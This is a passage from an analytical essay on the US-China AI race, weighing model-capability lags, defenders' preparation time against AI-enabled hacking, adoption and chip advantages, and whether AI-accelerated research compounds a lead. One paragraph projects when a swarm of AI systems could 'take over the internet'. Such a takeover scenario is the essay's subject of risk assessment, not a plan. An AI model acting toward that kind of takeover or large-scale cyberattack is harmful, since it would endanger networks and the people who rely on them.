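The forecast itself was a bigger problem, because the match on this index came two to five months sooner than scaling01 had projected in July. K3 was much weaker in cyber than in general work, so the match doesn't show that K3.1 Pro hacks as well as Mythos, and defenders may still have some time.

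Defenders should plan for the short end of the range, because preparing a network three months late leaves it open to attack, while preparing it three months early just means spending some money too soon. Chinese security services might get access to a model before its release, so defenders worried about them should count only the time until the model first works in China. Defenders usually have a little more time before a model's weights are released openly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that Moonshot posted K3's weights 11 days after the launch.

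The same reasoning extends Amodei's September warning about swarms to China. If an American swarm could take over the internet between March and September 2027, an internal lag of three to 13 months means a Chinese laboratory could build one between June 2027 and October 2028. That range is too wide to schedule repairs by, mostly because the lag is uncertain.

### Adoption and computing power as rival measures

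All these calculations compare the best models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, disputes that approach in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He studied how electricity changed the military balance and found that the change took decades and came mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. If AI spreads in the same way, a country that is six months behind on models but better at putting them to use could end up stronger.

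Recorded Future (2025) also judged that diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy, would very likely determine who wins. Bauschard adds that a drone force needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains as well as a good model. He would rather ask about particular advantages, such as whether China could carry out cyberattacks that American defenders could neither detect nor recover from.

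China has a good claim to lead in at least one kind of adoption. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports three billion downloads of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in six months. Downloads are a crude measure, since one developer can download a model many times and never use it for anything important. But Anthropic takes adoption seriously. In Senate testimony, Tarun Chhabra, who works on its national security policy, described global diffusion as a second dimension of the competition (Chhabra, 2025).

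RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep its real advantage in the number and quality of its chips. The prediction was wrong on Epoch AI's index, where China ended the year eight and a half months behind, but the argument about chips doesn't depend on it. Parrack calculates that if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker.

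Even people who reject the model gap as a measure disagree about who is ahead, but they agree that a few months' difference between models matters little. That seems right for factories and armies but less so for hacking, because an attacker can use a new model without first building a factory or retraining a workforce.

The main reply is that small leads could compound, because better AI helps build better AI. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a country that falls behind might never catch up. In the Cold War, by contrast, the United States could always respond to a Soviet lead in missiles by building more.

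There is some evidence that the process has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. After seeing this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

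Suppose an American company reaches a level of AI that doubles its research speed, and a Chinese company reaches the same level three months later. In those three months, the American company makes as much progress as it used to make in six. If the lag is nine months, it makes 18 months' worth. The Chinese company then speeds up too, so it stays three or nine months behind, but the difference in what the two companies' models can do has doubled. Brose's claim that the Chinese company could never catch up would be right only if the lag kept growing, perhaps because the company had fewer chips and could no longer distil American models.

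ChinAI considers this reply but doubts that AI research can avoid the usual delays of adoption. When OpenAI built a software product without any manually written code, its engineers had to reorganise how they worked, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic has sped up despite such problems, but the estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. A three-month error in the estimated lag equals about four months of progress at the old pace if the low figure is right, and nine months if the high one is.
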